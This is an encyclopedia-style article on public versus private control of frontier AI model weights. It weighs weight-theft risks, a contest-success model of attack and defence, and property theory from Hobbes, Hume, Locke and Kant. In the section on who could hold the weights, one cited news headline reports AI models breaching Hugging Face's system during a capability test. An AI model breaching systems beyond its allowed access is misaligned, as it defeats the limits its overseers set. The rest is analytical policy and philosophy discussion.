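# Public versus private control over exclusive access to frontier AI model weights

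## What exclusive possession of model weights means

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and its weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A handful of companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models as a service. The debate over public and private control concerns whether that arrangement can rest on the companies' own security measures, secrecy and contracts, or depends on courts, police, regulators and intelligence services. People also disagree about whether a state, or several states jointly, should hold the weights instead. Parts of the debate are much older than AI. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can own land or an invention before there is a government to protect the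 owner.

### The file and the machines that run it

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of those connections. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. When training ends, the developer saves them to a file, which a person could open but not usefully read.

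That file contains the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weights attract thieves because running a model costs so much less than training one. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model without the chips, data and methods that a rival would need to reproduce it.

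The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take roughly four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders, since unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to notice and block than the copying of a short document.

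Developers can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to about 1.4 terabytes. The cloud provider Hyperstack downloaded the model and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes in 96 files. The difference probably comes from scaling factors that accompany the four-bit numbers and from parts of the model stored at higher precision.

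Someone with a copy of the weights on a portable drive still needs hardware to run them. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the whole file has to be available. The launch recipe in *Kimi K3*, by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, splits the model over 16 chips in two machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. One user on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the files, guessed that the necessary chips would cost between $875,000 and $1.4 million, but nobody there had verified the figure.

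A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), though RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal it. These hurdles stop a hobbyist, but they would not stop a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group, which could buy or rent the chips.

### Copy, exclusion, access and title

People who say a company "controls" a model may mean any of four things. The company may hold a copy of the weights. It may have exclusive possession, meaning that it holds a copy and keeps everyone else from having one. It may control access, meaning that it decides who can use the model through its service without getting a copy. Or it may have title, a right to exclude others that they must respect even when the company could not stop them.

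Kimi K3 is a case where different parties have different combinations of the four. Moonshot holds a copy of the weights but has given up exclusion, because anyone may download them (models released this way are called "open-weight"). It still asserts rights over the weights through a licence. The American chip maker NVIDIA (2026) runs its own copy and sets the terms on which people may use that copy, while stating on the same page that it does not own the model. A customer who pays Moonshot for each request has only access.

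Bengio and colleagues rank models by how much access outsiders have. At the lowest level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next levels are use through a chat application, use through an API (a programming interface that lets a customer's own software send requests), and customer adjustments to the model through the API. At all of these levels, the developer can still cut a customer off or repair a fault for everyone at once. The developer loses both powers at the next level, where outsiders can download the model.

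Even exclusive possession usually involves more than one party. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it distributed the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only to its partner Microsoft and that others got access through an API. Two companies then had the weights, with a contract between them.

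The difference between having a copy of a model and having access to it matters to governments too. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy controls the model on its own terms, while one that buys access depends on the vendor's usage policy and on the vendor staying in business. He wrote just after the United States had designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. His preprint is a polemic, and its larger thesis, that closed models have lost their lasting advantage, is open to doubt, but his point about dependence holds even if that thesis is wrong.

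Lawyers disagree about what possession is. The nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny defined it as a condition in which a person can physically deal with a thing and exclude everyone else from dealing with it. In *Possessing Intangibles*, Marinotti (2022) quotes this definition but rejects its emphasis on physical control. He argues that possession makes a claim on a thing visible to outsiders, so that the law can fairly expect them to keep off, and that it can do this for digital assets as well as for land or wild animals. Marinotti's concept helps with disputes over title, but Savigny's is the relevant one for whether a company can keep a foreign intelligence service off its servers.

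### Why weights are an odd thing to possess

Someone who steals model weights makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Unlike recovering a stolen car, recovering the stolen file would achieve little, since no one could be sure that it was the last copy.

*Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, describes ideas in much the same way. A person can possess an idea exclusively as long as he keeps it to himself. Once he reveals it, everyone has it, and he has no less of it than before, just as a man who lets a neighbour light a candle from his own still has his light. Jefferson concluded that inventions cannot be property by nature, although society may grant inventors an exclusive right as an encouragement.

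Jefferson's comparison of ideas to a candle flame is a close but imperfect fit for model weights. Weights are easier to confine than ideas because a frontier model does not fit in a human head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. The owner of copied weights also loses more than the candle metaphor suggests, because whoever holds the copy can compete with the owner. If the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, copying also puts the public at risk, since the holder can remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored.

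A single leak can permanently end exclusivity. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone with permission to hold a copy does not count as theft. The lack of documented thefts is also only limited reassurance, because a competent thief leaves the original in place and has no reason to announce the copy.

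A company can turn a closed model into an open one in an afternoon, but nobody can recall the weights once copies circulate. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined people will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

### Four claims about the state

Arguments for public control of weights tend to run together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

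The security claim is that without a state the holder cannot keep others out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) come close to this claim in *AI Security Priorities*, where they write that the few private laboratories at the frontier face threats from states that no single company can meet alone. They disclose, as a conflict of interest, that three of them work for a firm that sells security services to such laboratories. The security claim is about ability, so it can be true even of a holder with every right to its weights. Suppose, as John Locke and his followers argue, that people own what they make before any government exists. A company trains a model with its own chips and labour, and a foreign intelligence service copies it. The title claim is then false, because the company had a right to the weights without public law, but the security claim is still true, because the company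 lacked the means to defend that right.

The title claim is that without public law the holder has no right that binds others. Jefferson held a similar view of all lasting property: "Stable ownership is the gift of social law." The claim can be true even of a holder whose defences are perfect. Imagine a company on a platform at sea, outside every jurisdiction, that keeps its weights on computers with no network connection and employs guards whom nobody can bribe. It keeps everyone out without police, so the security claim fails. But if Jefferson was right, an outsider who obtained a copy without hurting anyone or breaking anything would violate no right of the company's.

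The restraint claim is that only enforceable public rules can bind the holder in how it treats everyone else, for example over the risks it imposes on them or the customers it turns away. The claim is more pressing for the company on the platform, because guards who keep out thieves also keep out inspectors. The restraint claim can therefore be true where the security claim is false. Conversely, a company might be unable to keep out foreign spies without its government's help, yet behave well without a regulator because its customers, insurers and suppliers would leave at the first abuse. Whether they would leave is a hard empirical question.

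The ownership claim is that the holder should itself be a state or a body of states. This does not follow from the other three claims, even if all of them are true. Police protect banks, the law settles who owns what is in them, and supervisors limit the risks they take, yet in many countries private shareholders own most banks. A state can likewise protect, legally recognise and limit a private holder of weights. The case for public ownership needs another premise, perhaps that no outside supervisor could keep up with such a company, or that nobody without a public mandate should have that much power. Someone who accepts the second premise might favour a public holder even if the private one were secure, rightful and well behaved. Public ownership would not remove the earlier problems either, since spies steal from governments too and a state with sole possession of a powerful model also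 needs restraining.

### Who could hold the weights

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| A company alone | The company and partners it chooses | The company |
| A company under public rules | The company and partners it chooses | The company, within limits that regulators and courts enforce |
| A company under state direction | The company | The government, in the cases it cares about |
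| A state | A public agency, laboratory or military service | The government |
| Several states | A joint body or its members | The members, under rules they agree |
| Nobody exclusively | Anyone who downloads a copy | Everyone with a copy, for that copy |

These arrangements overlap in practice. In July 2026, Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reported that the American government had considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models but held off after the company added safeguards. OpenAI released its own new models widely only after weeks of talks with officials. In both cases the company kept the weights, but the government had a say in how they were used. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would give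 the government a formal power to suspend a model's development or deployment over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Different models may also need different arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if the weights stayed closed.

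Private companies currently have exclusive possession of frontier model weights. Grogan names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading frontier laboratories, and all three keep the weights of their best models closed. According to Transformer, Chinese developers were still behind them in July 2026 and tended to publish their weights. The gap is not large. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 93.5 on a set of difficult science questions, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a broader expert-level exam without tools it scored only 43.5 against Fable's 53.3. No state or international body is publicly known to have exclusive possession of a frontier model. Grogan expects a classified line of government models to split off from the commercial ones, with capabilities that outsiders cannot measure.

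## Whether possession can be secure without a state

Every company that holds frontier weights operates in a country with police, courts and intelligence services, so nobody has seen how one would fare without them. The security claim, that a holder cannot keep others out without a state, therefore rests largely on general arguments about possession, most of which predate computers. Its opponents cite merchants, miners and protection firms that kept order, or might have kept it, without a state.

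### Hobbes on keeping what one has

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house should therefore expect others to band together and drive him out, and those who take his place will face the same danger from the next group.

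Hobbes argues that defence alone cannot keep possessions secure. Some people enjoy conquest and grow more powerful with each success, so those who only defend themselves will not last long. Striking first is then reasonable, which gives everyone else a reason to strike even earlier. Only "a common power to keep them all in awe" can stop this. Without one, a thing belongs to a person only "for so long as he can keep it". Hobbes concludes that hardly anyone would then farm, build or trade, because nobody could count on keeping the proceeds.

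Hobbes defines war as any period in which people have no assurance against attack, whether or not they are fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. A company that went ten years without a theft would not refute him, since it might still lack that assurance. He also expects people to keep taking private precautions under a state. Even with laws and armed officers, they lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their own children and servants. Heavy spending on corporate security is therefore compatible with his argument.

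Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) cites Hobbes on the dispute between Anthropic and the American government, but that dispute was about who may limit a model's uses. Neither Hobbes nor the other theorists of property discussed here considered a file that a thief can copy, so applying their arguments to weights goes beyond what they wrote.

Hobbes's premise that the weak can threaten the strong applies well to model weights. One employee with the right permissions can defeat an expensive security system by stealth, and several weak outsiders can combine. His premise that people become enemies when they want something they cannot both have applies less well, because two parties can run the same weights at once, though they cannot both have exclusive access. A thief who only wants to use the model has no need to drive the company out and has good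 reason to avoid detection, so spying is a more likely form of attack than a raid.

### Hume's convention

David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought that people could make their possessions safe through a convention, a shared practice that requires no promises. Each person leaves the other's goods alone, expecting the other to do the same. Hume compares them to two men who row a boat together without having promised to do so. The practice strengthens slowly, as people repeatedly suffer from breaches of it and learn to rely on one another's restraint.

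The convention covers only possessions, which a thief can carry off intact and which are too scarce for everyone to have enough. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and someone who injures another's body gains no use of it. Where there is plenty, as with air and water, Hume thinks people stop distinguishing between what is theirs and what belongs to others.

Weights fit this scheme awkwardly, because they are scarce only as long as the holder keeps others out. The few companies with secret models gain a good deal from a general practice of leaving such models alone, but an outsider without one gains little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might leave one another's weights alone even without courts, because they deal with one another repeatedly and each has something to lose, but their restraint would not bind anyone else.

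Later in the same work, in *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume explains that such conventions break down because people prefer a gain now to a greater good later. This weakness does little harm while possessions are few, because someone who already has a hut and a bow has little reason to take his neighbour's. Hume's example is Native American societies, which he believed obeyed a leader only in wartime. Large and rich societies offer stronger temptations, and their members need a government to make them keep rules they already accept. By that standard, convention alone would protect weights poorly, since the gain from stealing them is large and immediate, while the damage to general trust comes later and falls mostly on others.

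Hume disagrees with philosophers who held that people cannot live together at all without government. He thinks governments first arose from quarrels between societies. He argues that people who attack strangers fear only resistance, whereas people who attack a neighbour risk losing someone whose trade and company they need.

### Private order

Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, trace the modern debate to economists who began to model life without government in the early 1970s. Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock and James Buchanan reached conclusions close to those of Hobbes. They treated anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Michael Taylor replied in 1976 that people who deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating for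 as long as the others do, if the long-run benefits of cooperation outweigh the immediate gain from cheating.

In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman describes a market in which several private police firms work in the same area and people choose which one to hire. If one firm traces a customer's missing television to a client of another firm, the two firms could fight. But fighting is expensive and they will meet again, so they have reason to agree on a private judge. The arrangement requires that the firms deal with each other repeatedly and can hurt each other about equally. Somebody must also notice the theft, which is less certain with weights than with a television.

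Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with similar firms, which he calls protective associations, but he doubts that they would stay separate. When one association keeps winning its fights, the loser's clients switch to it. When two are evenly matched, they agree on a common court and in effect become one system. Either way, a dominant association emerges. In Powell and Stringham's summary, that association may then stop its competitors from enforcing rights by risky methods if it compensates them with protection, at which point it amounts to a minimal state. Nozick meant to show that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. For the security claim, his argument implies that private protection can work for a time but tends to turn into a state without anyone planning it.

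Konrad and Skaperdas, two economists who modelled markets for protection, are more pessimistic than Nozick or Friedman. In their model, self-governance serves people best but is hard to sustain. Competing lords typically emerge and use up everything that collective protection saves, and the population can end up worse off than with no protection at all. Benson (1999) is more hopeful about private rules in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance*. He thinks they evolve because they reduce the losses from conflict, but he allows that people with an advantage in violence may organise extortion instead.

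The California gold rush offers historical evidence. When it began in 1848, the United States had only just taken California from Mexico, and no effective law settled who could mine where. The miners in each camp agreed on the size of a claim and the work a man had to do to keep it, and they backed one another against intruders. John Umbeck argued in *Might Makes Rights* (1981) that these rules still rested on force. In his theory, a group could keep the peace only by giving each member at least as much as he could have taken by fighting. Since most miners carried guns and were about equally dangerous, he expected claims of roughly equal value, with smaller plots where the ground was richer. He found the miners' rules broadly consistent with that.

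Unlike a gold claim, which one party can work at a time in full view of the neighbours, model weights are hidden and nobody can divide them into plots. Umbeck's bargain still has a rough counterpart. A company that sells access gives potential thieves part of what they could get by stealing, so those who are content with access have less reason to steal. The bargain fails with anyone who wants to run the model unobserved or remove its safeguards, because both require a copy.

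Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, adds the example of medieval European merchants, who set up their own courts to settle trade disputes. He retells the case of John of Homing, a wholesaler who sold herring that was supposed to match a three-barrel sample, though much of it was sticklebacks and rotten fish. His fellow merchants told him to make good the difference, and he paid because otherwise nobody would have dealt with him again. Dowd also cites Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill, who found that private agencies in the American West protected property and soon turned to arbitration because fighting was costly. He gives no figures on theft or killing there, and some of the order came from vigilance committees that tried people and carried out the sentences.

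The merchants' sanction worked only on people who wanted to keep trading. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in an overview of the economics of conflict, also point out that a longer future together can lead parties to fight rather than settle, since a victory now may weaken an opponent for years.

### When order without a ruler lasts

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, worked out conditions under which order without a ruler can survive. By anarchy he meant a system in which contenders seize and defend resources with no regulation from above. Each contender splits its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much of the total each one holds. The rule that turns effort into shares is a "contest success function". If two contenders put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, the first contender's share is:

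p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter, which measures how much an advantage in fighting effort increases a contender's share of the total. A contender that fights twice as hard as its opponent gets 59% of the total when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2.

In a simple example, two clans share 100 fields, with 60 held by one and 40 by the other. Each clan puts a third of its resources into fighting every year, so in the first year the larger clan puts in 20 units and the smaller one about 13. The result determines how many fields each clan holds, and therefore how much it can put into fighting the next year. The table gives the larger clan's holding under three values of m.

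| Decisiveness | At the start | After one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 60 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| m = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| m = 2 | 60 | 69.2 | 83.5 | 96.2 |

Each contest raises the ratio between the two holdings to the power m. When m is below 1, the holdings move towards equality and both clans survive. When m is above 1, the larger clan turns its gains into more fighting strength and soon has nearly everything. Anarchy can therefore last only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns.

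Hirshleifer adds a second condition, that everyone's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. Suppose the two clans are equal and each chooses its level of fighting to maximise its own long-run income. In the long run, land won this year supports fighting next year, which raises the effective exponent from m to m/(1 − m). Each clan then fights until the extra land is no longer worth the lost harvest, which happens when it uses a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources for fighting. At m = 0.5 the fraction is one third, so a clan with 50 fields lives on the harvest of about 33. At m = 0.9 it is 82%, which leaves the harvest of about nine. If a clan needs the harvest of 20 fields to survive, anarchy fails once m passes 0.75, even though neither clan has conquered the other.

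When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either formless disorder, which he calls "amorphy", or a more organised system such as a hierarchy. Dowd accepted this account of violent order but objected that it left out peaceful anarchy. Hirshleifer had written that the parties could always gain from a peaceful settlement but had no superior authority to enforce one. Dowd answered that they could enforce it themselves, as medieval merchants did. His objection is fair mainly where the parties need each other.

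### Where weights do not fit the model

When one clan gains ten fields, the other loses ten. A thief who copies weights leaves the company's own copy in place, so the formula applies to the theft of weights only if its result is read as the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a company puts ten times as much effort into defence as a small group of thieves puts into attack. The thieves' chance of success is then 24% when m is 0.5, 9% when m is 1 and 1% when m is 2.

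Low decisiveness keeps the peace between clans because the weaker clan never loses everything. It hurts a company with secret weights because even weak thieves get a fair chance, and one success ends exclusivity. Exclusive possession looks more like what Hirshleifer regards as the collapse of anarchy, in which one party holds everything. A company can be confident of it only if effort is decisive and the company is much stronger than any attacker. If the attacker is a state that outspends the company ten to one, higher decisiveness (m) helps the state, raising its chance of success from 76% when m is 0.5 to 99% when m is 2.

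Repeated theft attempts weaken a company's position because it cannot make its weights secret again once they are stolen, whereas a clan that loses a field can win it back the next year. If ten independent attempts each have a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%.

Unlike a clan that loses its fields, a company whose model weights are stolen keeps its means of defence, although competition from the copy may cut its income. The thief may become more dangerous if the stolen model is good at cyberattacks. A thief who wants an advantage over everyone else also has a reason to keep the copy secret, so two parties might hold the weights before exclusive possession disappears altogether. The company would then depend on the thief's security as well as its own to keep the weights from others.

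These percentages illustrate the argument and are not estimates of risk. No published work appears to measure m for attacks on model weights, and the formula itself is open to question. In a 1989 note, Hirshleifer argued that formulas based on the difference between the two sides' efforts deserved at least as much attention as those based on the ratio. Doubling a small budget considerably improves a company's odds under a ratio formula, but under a difference formula it barely narrows the gap with a very large opponent. A company's defence also depends on choices that total effort doesn't measure, such as how many machines hold the weights.

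### A company against a foreign intelligence service

A foreign state's intelligence service is the hardest opponent for a private holder. It does not need the company's goodwill or trade, so ostracism does not deter it, and it will not submit to a private judge. It has far more money and people than the company, so it need not fear a costly fight the way Friedman's police firms fear one with each other. Nearly everything that sustains private order is missing, which leaves a situation close to Hume's description of war between strangers, in which attackers worry only about resistance.

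The company's own government can remove part of the danger of theft. It can prosecute employees who sell secrets, domestic competitors who buy them and foreign agents on its territory. The threat of home searches and prison makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit insiders. But the government can do little about an intelligence officer who breaks into the company's network from abroad. His state has no reason to hand him over, and an indictment will have little effect unless he travels.

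Hobbes recognised that states have no common power above them. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other, and mentioned their forts, guns and "continual spies upon their neighbours". People who set up a state end the war among themselves, but their sovereign remains in a state of war with all the others. Hobbes thought this bearable because sovereigns support their subjects' industry while they watch one another. That is plausible for farms and workshops, since a country can lose a border village and later recover it, but it is less reassuring for a secret such as model weights, which a single successful spy can expose.

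If possession is secure only under a power that rules everyone who might steal, neither a company nor its government can possess the weights securely, because foreign intelligence services are outside that government's authority. This strict reading of the security claim proves more than its supporters usually want. A weaker reading, that a company facing a state needs an ally of similar strength, is easier to defend, and the company's own state is the obvious ally. Hobbes himself said that the weak can match the strong by joining with others. An allied state can warn the company about operations it has detected, catch spies and threaten to retaliate. The threat works only if someone notices the theft and can establish who was behind it. States may also agree to leave certain targets alone, though treaties and joint bodies raise problems of their own.

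AI companies could form a private alliance to pool their security staff and warn each other of attacks, which would probably help all of them. To deter a foreign intelligence service without the state, however, they would also need their own spies and the ability to strike back. Warren Samuels, one of the economists Powell and Stringham discuss, objected to private law enforcement in general because the agencies would be private in name but equivalent to governments. An alliance of companies with its own intelligence service and offensive hackers would come close to fitting that description.

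Existing states would also be unlikely to tolerate such an alliance. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American policy towards frontier AI, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers, and he expects them to do the same with frontier AI. Officials will ask, for example, whether someone could steal models from a company's data centres. Leicht calls the companies' usual answers "probabilistic and time-limited" and thinks that no intelligence official will accept them. This political forecast gives a reason to expect governments to step in, but it is not evidence that they would guard the weights better, and an honest government would have to give a probabilistic answer too.

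Leicht also expects the capabilities that make today's frontier models dangerous to spread eventually to open models on ordinary computers. If skill at breaking into networks spreads with them, Hobbes's premise of equality will become truer, and a company will face many more possible attackers. Most of those attackers would live under a government that could arrest them, so ordinary policing and cooperation between police forces would help far more against them than against a rival state's spies.

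A company that relies on its own government for protection also risks having that government copy the weights. A government able to keep a foreign intelligence service out of the company's computers probably has the means to do so. Konrad and Skaperdas's competing lords, who consume the gains from the protection they provide, are an extreme version of this problem. If the government did take a copy, the company could complain only to that government's courts.

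## Whether possession can be a right without a state

A company that complains that someone stole a copy of its weights assumes that the thief had a duty not to take it. The title claim is that nobody has such a duty until public law creates it. Immanuel Kant argued for a version of this claim in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). A century earlier, John Locke had argued instead that people set up governments to protect what they already own.

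### Holding a thing and having it

In *Private right*, the first part of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant calls a thing rightfully someone's own if anyone who uses it without that person's consent wrongs him. The wrong is easy to explain while the person is holding the thing. A thief who pulls an apple out of someone's hand has to grab or push him. That violates what Kant considers the only right people have from birth, the freedom not to be subject to another person's choice.

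Ownership has to cover things the owner is not holding or occupying. Tan (2025), in *What is Provisional Possession?*, gives the example of a bicycle, which a stranger may not ride without permission even when the owner is away. Kant therefore distinguishes physical possession, which lasts only while someone holds or occupies a thing, from "intelligible" possession, a purely legal connection that continues after the owner leaves it. He calls it intelligible because people can think of the connection but not see it.

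Kant holds that intelligible possession must be possible. People pursue their purposes by using objects. A rule that nobody could ever own a usable object would put such objects beyond lawful use, which would restrict everyone's freedom without protecting anyone's. This shows only that there must be some way to own things, not who owns what.

### Why one person cannot bind everyone else

Someone who fences an unowned field claims to impose a new duty on everyone else to keep off it, even when he is away. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, thinks this makes acquisition different from other ways people affect one another. If a collector buys a rare stamp that others were saving up for, he disappoints them, but they already had a duty to leave it alone when the seller owned it. If someone leads a group of children along a quiet trail, other hikers lose their solitude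 but acquire no new duty.

Kant denies that one person's will can give everyone else a new duty. He considers people equal by birth, meaning that nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. Someone who makes law for everyone else by fencing a field violates that equality. Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, since any one person could keep a thing out of use by refusing. Kant's answer is a general rule that lets anyone acquire unowned things in a specified way. The rule is made in the name of everyone, including the people it excludes. Someone who fences a field under it still acts on his own initiative, but he uses a power that everyone has given him. Kant calls the will behind such a rule "omnilateral", meaning from all sides.

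Ripstein reads Kant as finding three separate defects in the state of nature, the condition of people who live without a state:

- **Authority.** Nobody can create new duties for everyone else, so people need a legislature.
- **Assurance.** Someone who leaves his neighbour's goods alone, with no assurance that the neighbour will do the same, puts himself at the neighbour's service. Kant concludes that he has no duty to hold back until a public power protects both of them.
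- **Judgment.** Two neighbours may honestly disagree about where a boundary runs, and neither has to accept the other's opinion. They need a court with authority over both.

Hobbes blamed fear and rivalry for the insecurity of possessions, but Kant thought his own objections would apply "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Better guards would therefore not answer Kant's objections. According to Ripstein, private associations would not answer them either, because an association has only the powers its members give it, and members can leave. By this reasoning, the medieval merchants' courts had no authority over a stranger who had never joined them.

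Kant concludes that possession without a state is only "provisional". It becomes conclusive in a "civil condition", in which public institutions make, apply and enforce the law. People have a duty to enter a civil condition with anyone they cannot avoid dealing with, and they may force those who refuse.

### How much force provisional possession has

Kant's remarks on provisional possession are hard to reconcile. Vujeva (2025) points out in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will* that Kant sometimes treats such possession as a right that others must respect, but also writes that nobody has to refrain from encroaching on what another possesses. Kant also says the state's task is to secure what people already have, but elsewhere writes that the law determines and allots it.

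Hasan (2018), in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, describes two common readings of Kant. On the weak reading, people can make rightful claims to property before there is a state and lack only the institutions that would make those claims secure. On the strong reading, anyone who makes such a claim wrongs others. Hasan proposes a third reading, in which people wrong nobody by making these claims, but make them looking ahead to a time when no one settles them one-sidedly. Vujeva largely agrees, but thinks the claims already get some moral force from the united will of all who share the earth's surface, an idea Kant assumes even in the state of nature, though only a state can turn them into full property rights.

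Some of Kant's other remarks suggest that provisional possession does bind other people. He condemned European settlers who took land by force or deceptive purchase from peoples who had no state in his sense, which would be odd if first possession imposed no duties on outsiders. He also wrote that a possessor who is ready to enter a civil condition may rightly resist an intruder who is not, but only until the intruder agrees to join. Provisional possession would then count against people who refuse a common judge, but it would not settle a dispute between people who accept one.

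Ripstein allows less, since he thinks that without a state people may use force to keep a thing only while they physically possess it, and only when taking it would interfere with their bodies. On his view, any further force is aggression, which others may resist.

### Locke's reply

Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns in a forest that belongs to nobody in particular adds his labour to them and makes them his. He needs nobody's consent, because people would have starved waiting for it. But he must leave "enough and as good" for others. Governments come later, to supply a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out sentences.

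These are almost the same institutions that Ripstein finds in Kant, but Locke wants them for a different reason. He thinks people without a government already have property rights but apply them with bias and often lack the strength to enforce them.

Kant objects that work on a piece of land cannot make it the worker's own, because anyone who works on land that is not already his loses his effort to the owner. Ploughing is only a sign that someone claims the land, and other signs take less effort. He suspects that the labour theory rests on imagining that things can owe something to the people who work on them, when only people can have duties. Ripstein adds that the "enough and as good" condition does not explain what entitles a settler to impose a new duty on others. Leaving plenty for them only makes that duty lighter.

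The philosopher John Simmons defends Locke with examples of people who impose duties on others without asking, such as by writing wills, occupying public tennis courts or registering inventions at the patent office. Ripstein replies that these acts all depend on public institutions. Registering a device with a private person, for example, would not give its inventor the right to stop everyone else from making it.

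The political philosopher Billy Christmas has developed a better defence of Locke, in which acquisition creates no new duty. If people have always had a duty to respect what others legitimately acquire, a new claim only adds to what that duty covers. Ripstein accepts similar reasoning about bodies. When someone sits down on an empty patch of grass, others must keep off it, but only because they already had a duty not to push him. The defence then depends largely on whether people can tell, without a lawmaker, what counts as acquiring a thing and how much of it they have acquired. That is easy for an apple but hard for a forest that two people have entered from opposite sides.

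### The case for staying out of the state

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, start from Kant's idea of freedom and reach the opposite conclusion. They rely on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a right, which gives someone else a duty, and a mere liberty, which does not. Both teams in a football match are free to score, for example, but neither has to let the other do so. If nobody in the state of nature has a duty to leave other people's possessions alone, provisional ownership is not a right and so cannot justify forcing anyone into a state.

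That leaves freedom, the one right everyone has from birth. Slenzok and Trzcionka argue that states restrict it more than private law does. A small group of lawmakers imposes its will on everyone else and can change the law at any time. Kant himself wrote that the head of state may coerce others while nobody may coerce him. Christmas also points out that founding a state is as one-sided as fencing a field. Private law grows out of contracts and the rulings of judges both sides chose, and it spreads only as other people adopt it. Slenzok and Trzcionka conclude that people have a duty to stay out of the state unless something outweighs that duty. They say this holds only if private conventions work in practice, and they concede that a state would arguably be better than constant fighting between private enforcers.

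Kantians have several answers to the charge that provisional ownership is empty. Vujeva quotes Kant's remark that if nothing were even provisionally anyone's, there would be no command to leave the state of nature, so Kant evidently thought provisional possession had some force. If it imposes a duty on people who refuse a common judge, it is also a right by Hohfeld's definition. Martin Stone and Rafeeq Hasan argue that someone who demands respect for his own claim commits himself to a system that respects everyone's. Slenzok and Trzcionka reply that an enforceable duty to join such a system would have to rest on an enforceable right, and most Kantians deny that property gives anyone such a right before there is a state.

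*Freedom, property rights and the state* (Vujeva, 2026) avoids this objection by starting from freedom. Vujeva argues that freedom indirectly requires property and that people can acquire property conclusively only in a civil condition, so they have a duty to enter one. This argument needs no earlier property right, but it assumes that private institutions could not make acquisition conclusive.

The charge that states are one-sided is harder to answer. Ripstein himself asks how an institution staffed by "ordinary fallible human beings" can have powers that none of them has. He answers that officials act under an authority that everyone has conferred. But this describes a state that works as it should, and real governments may not work that way.

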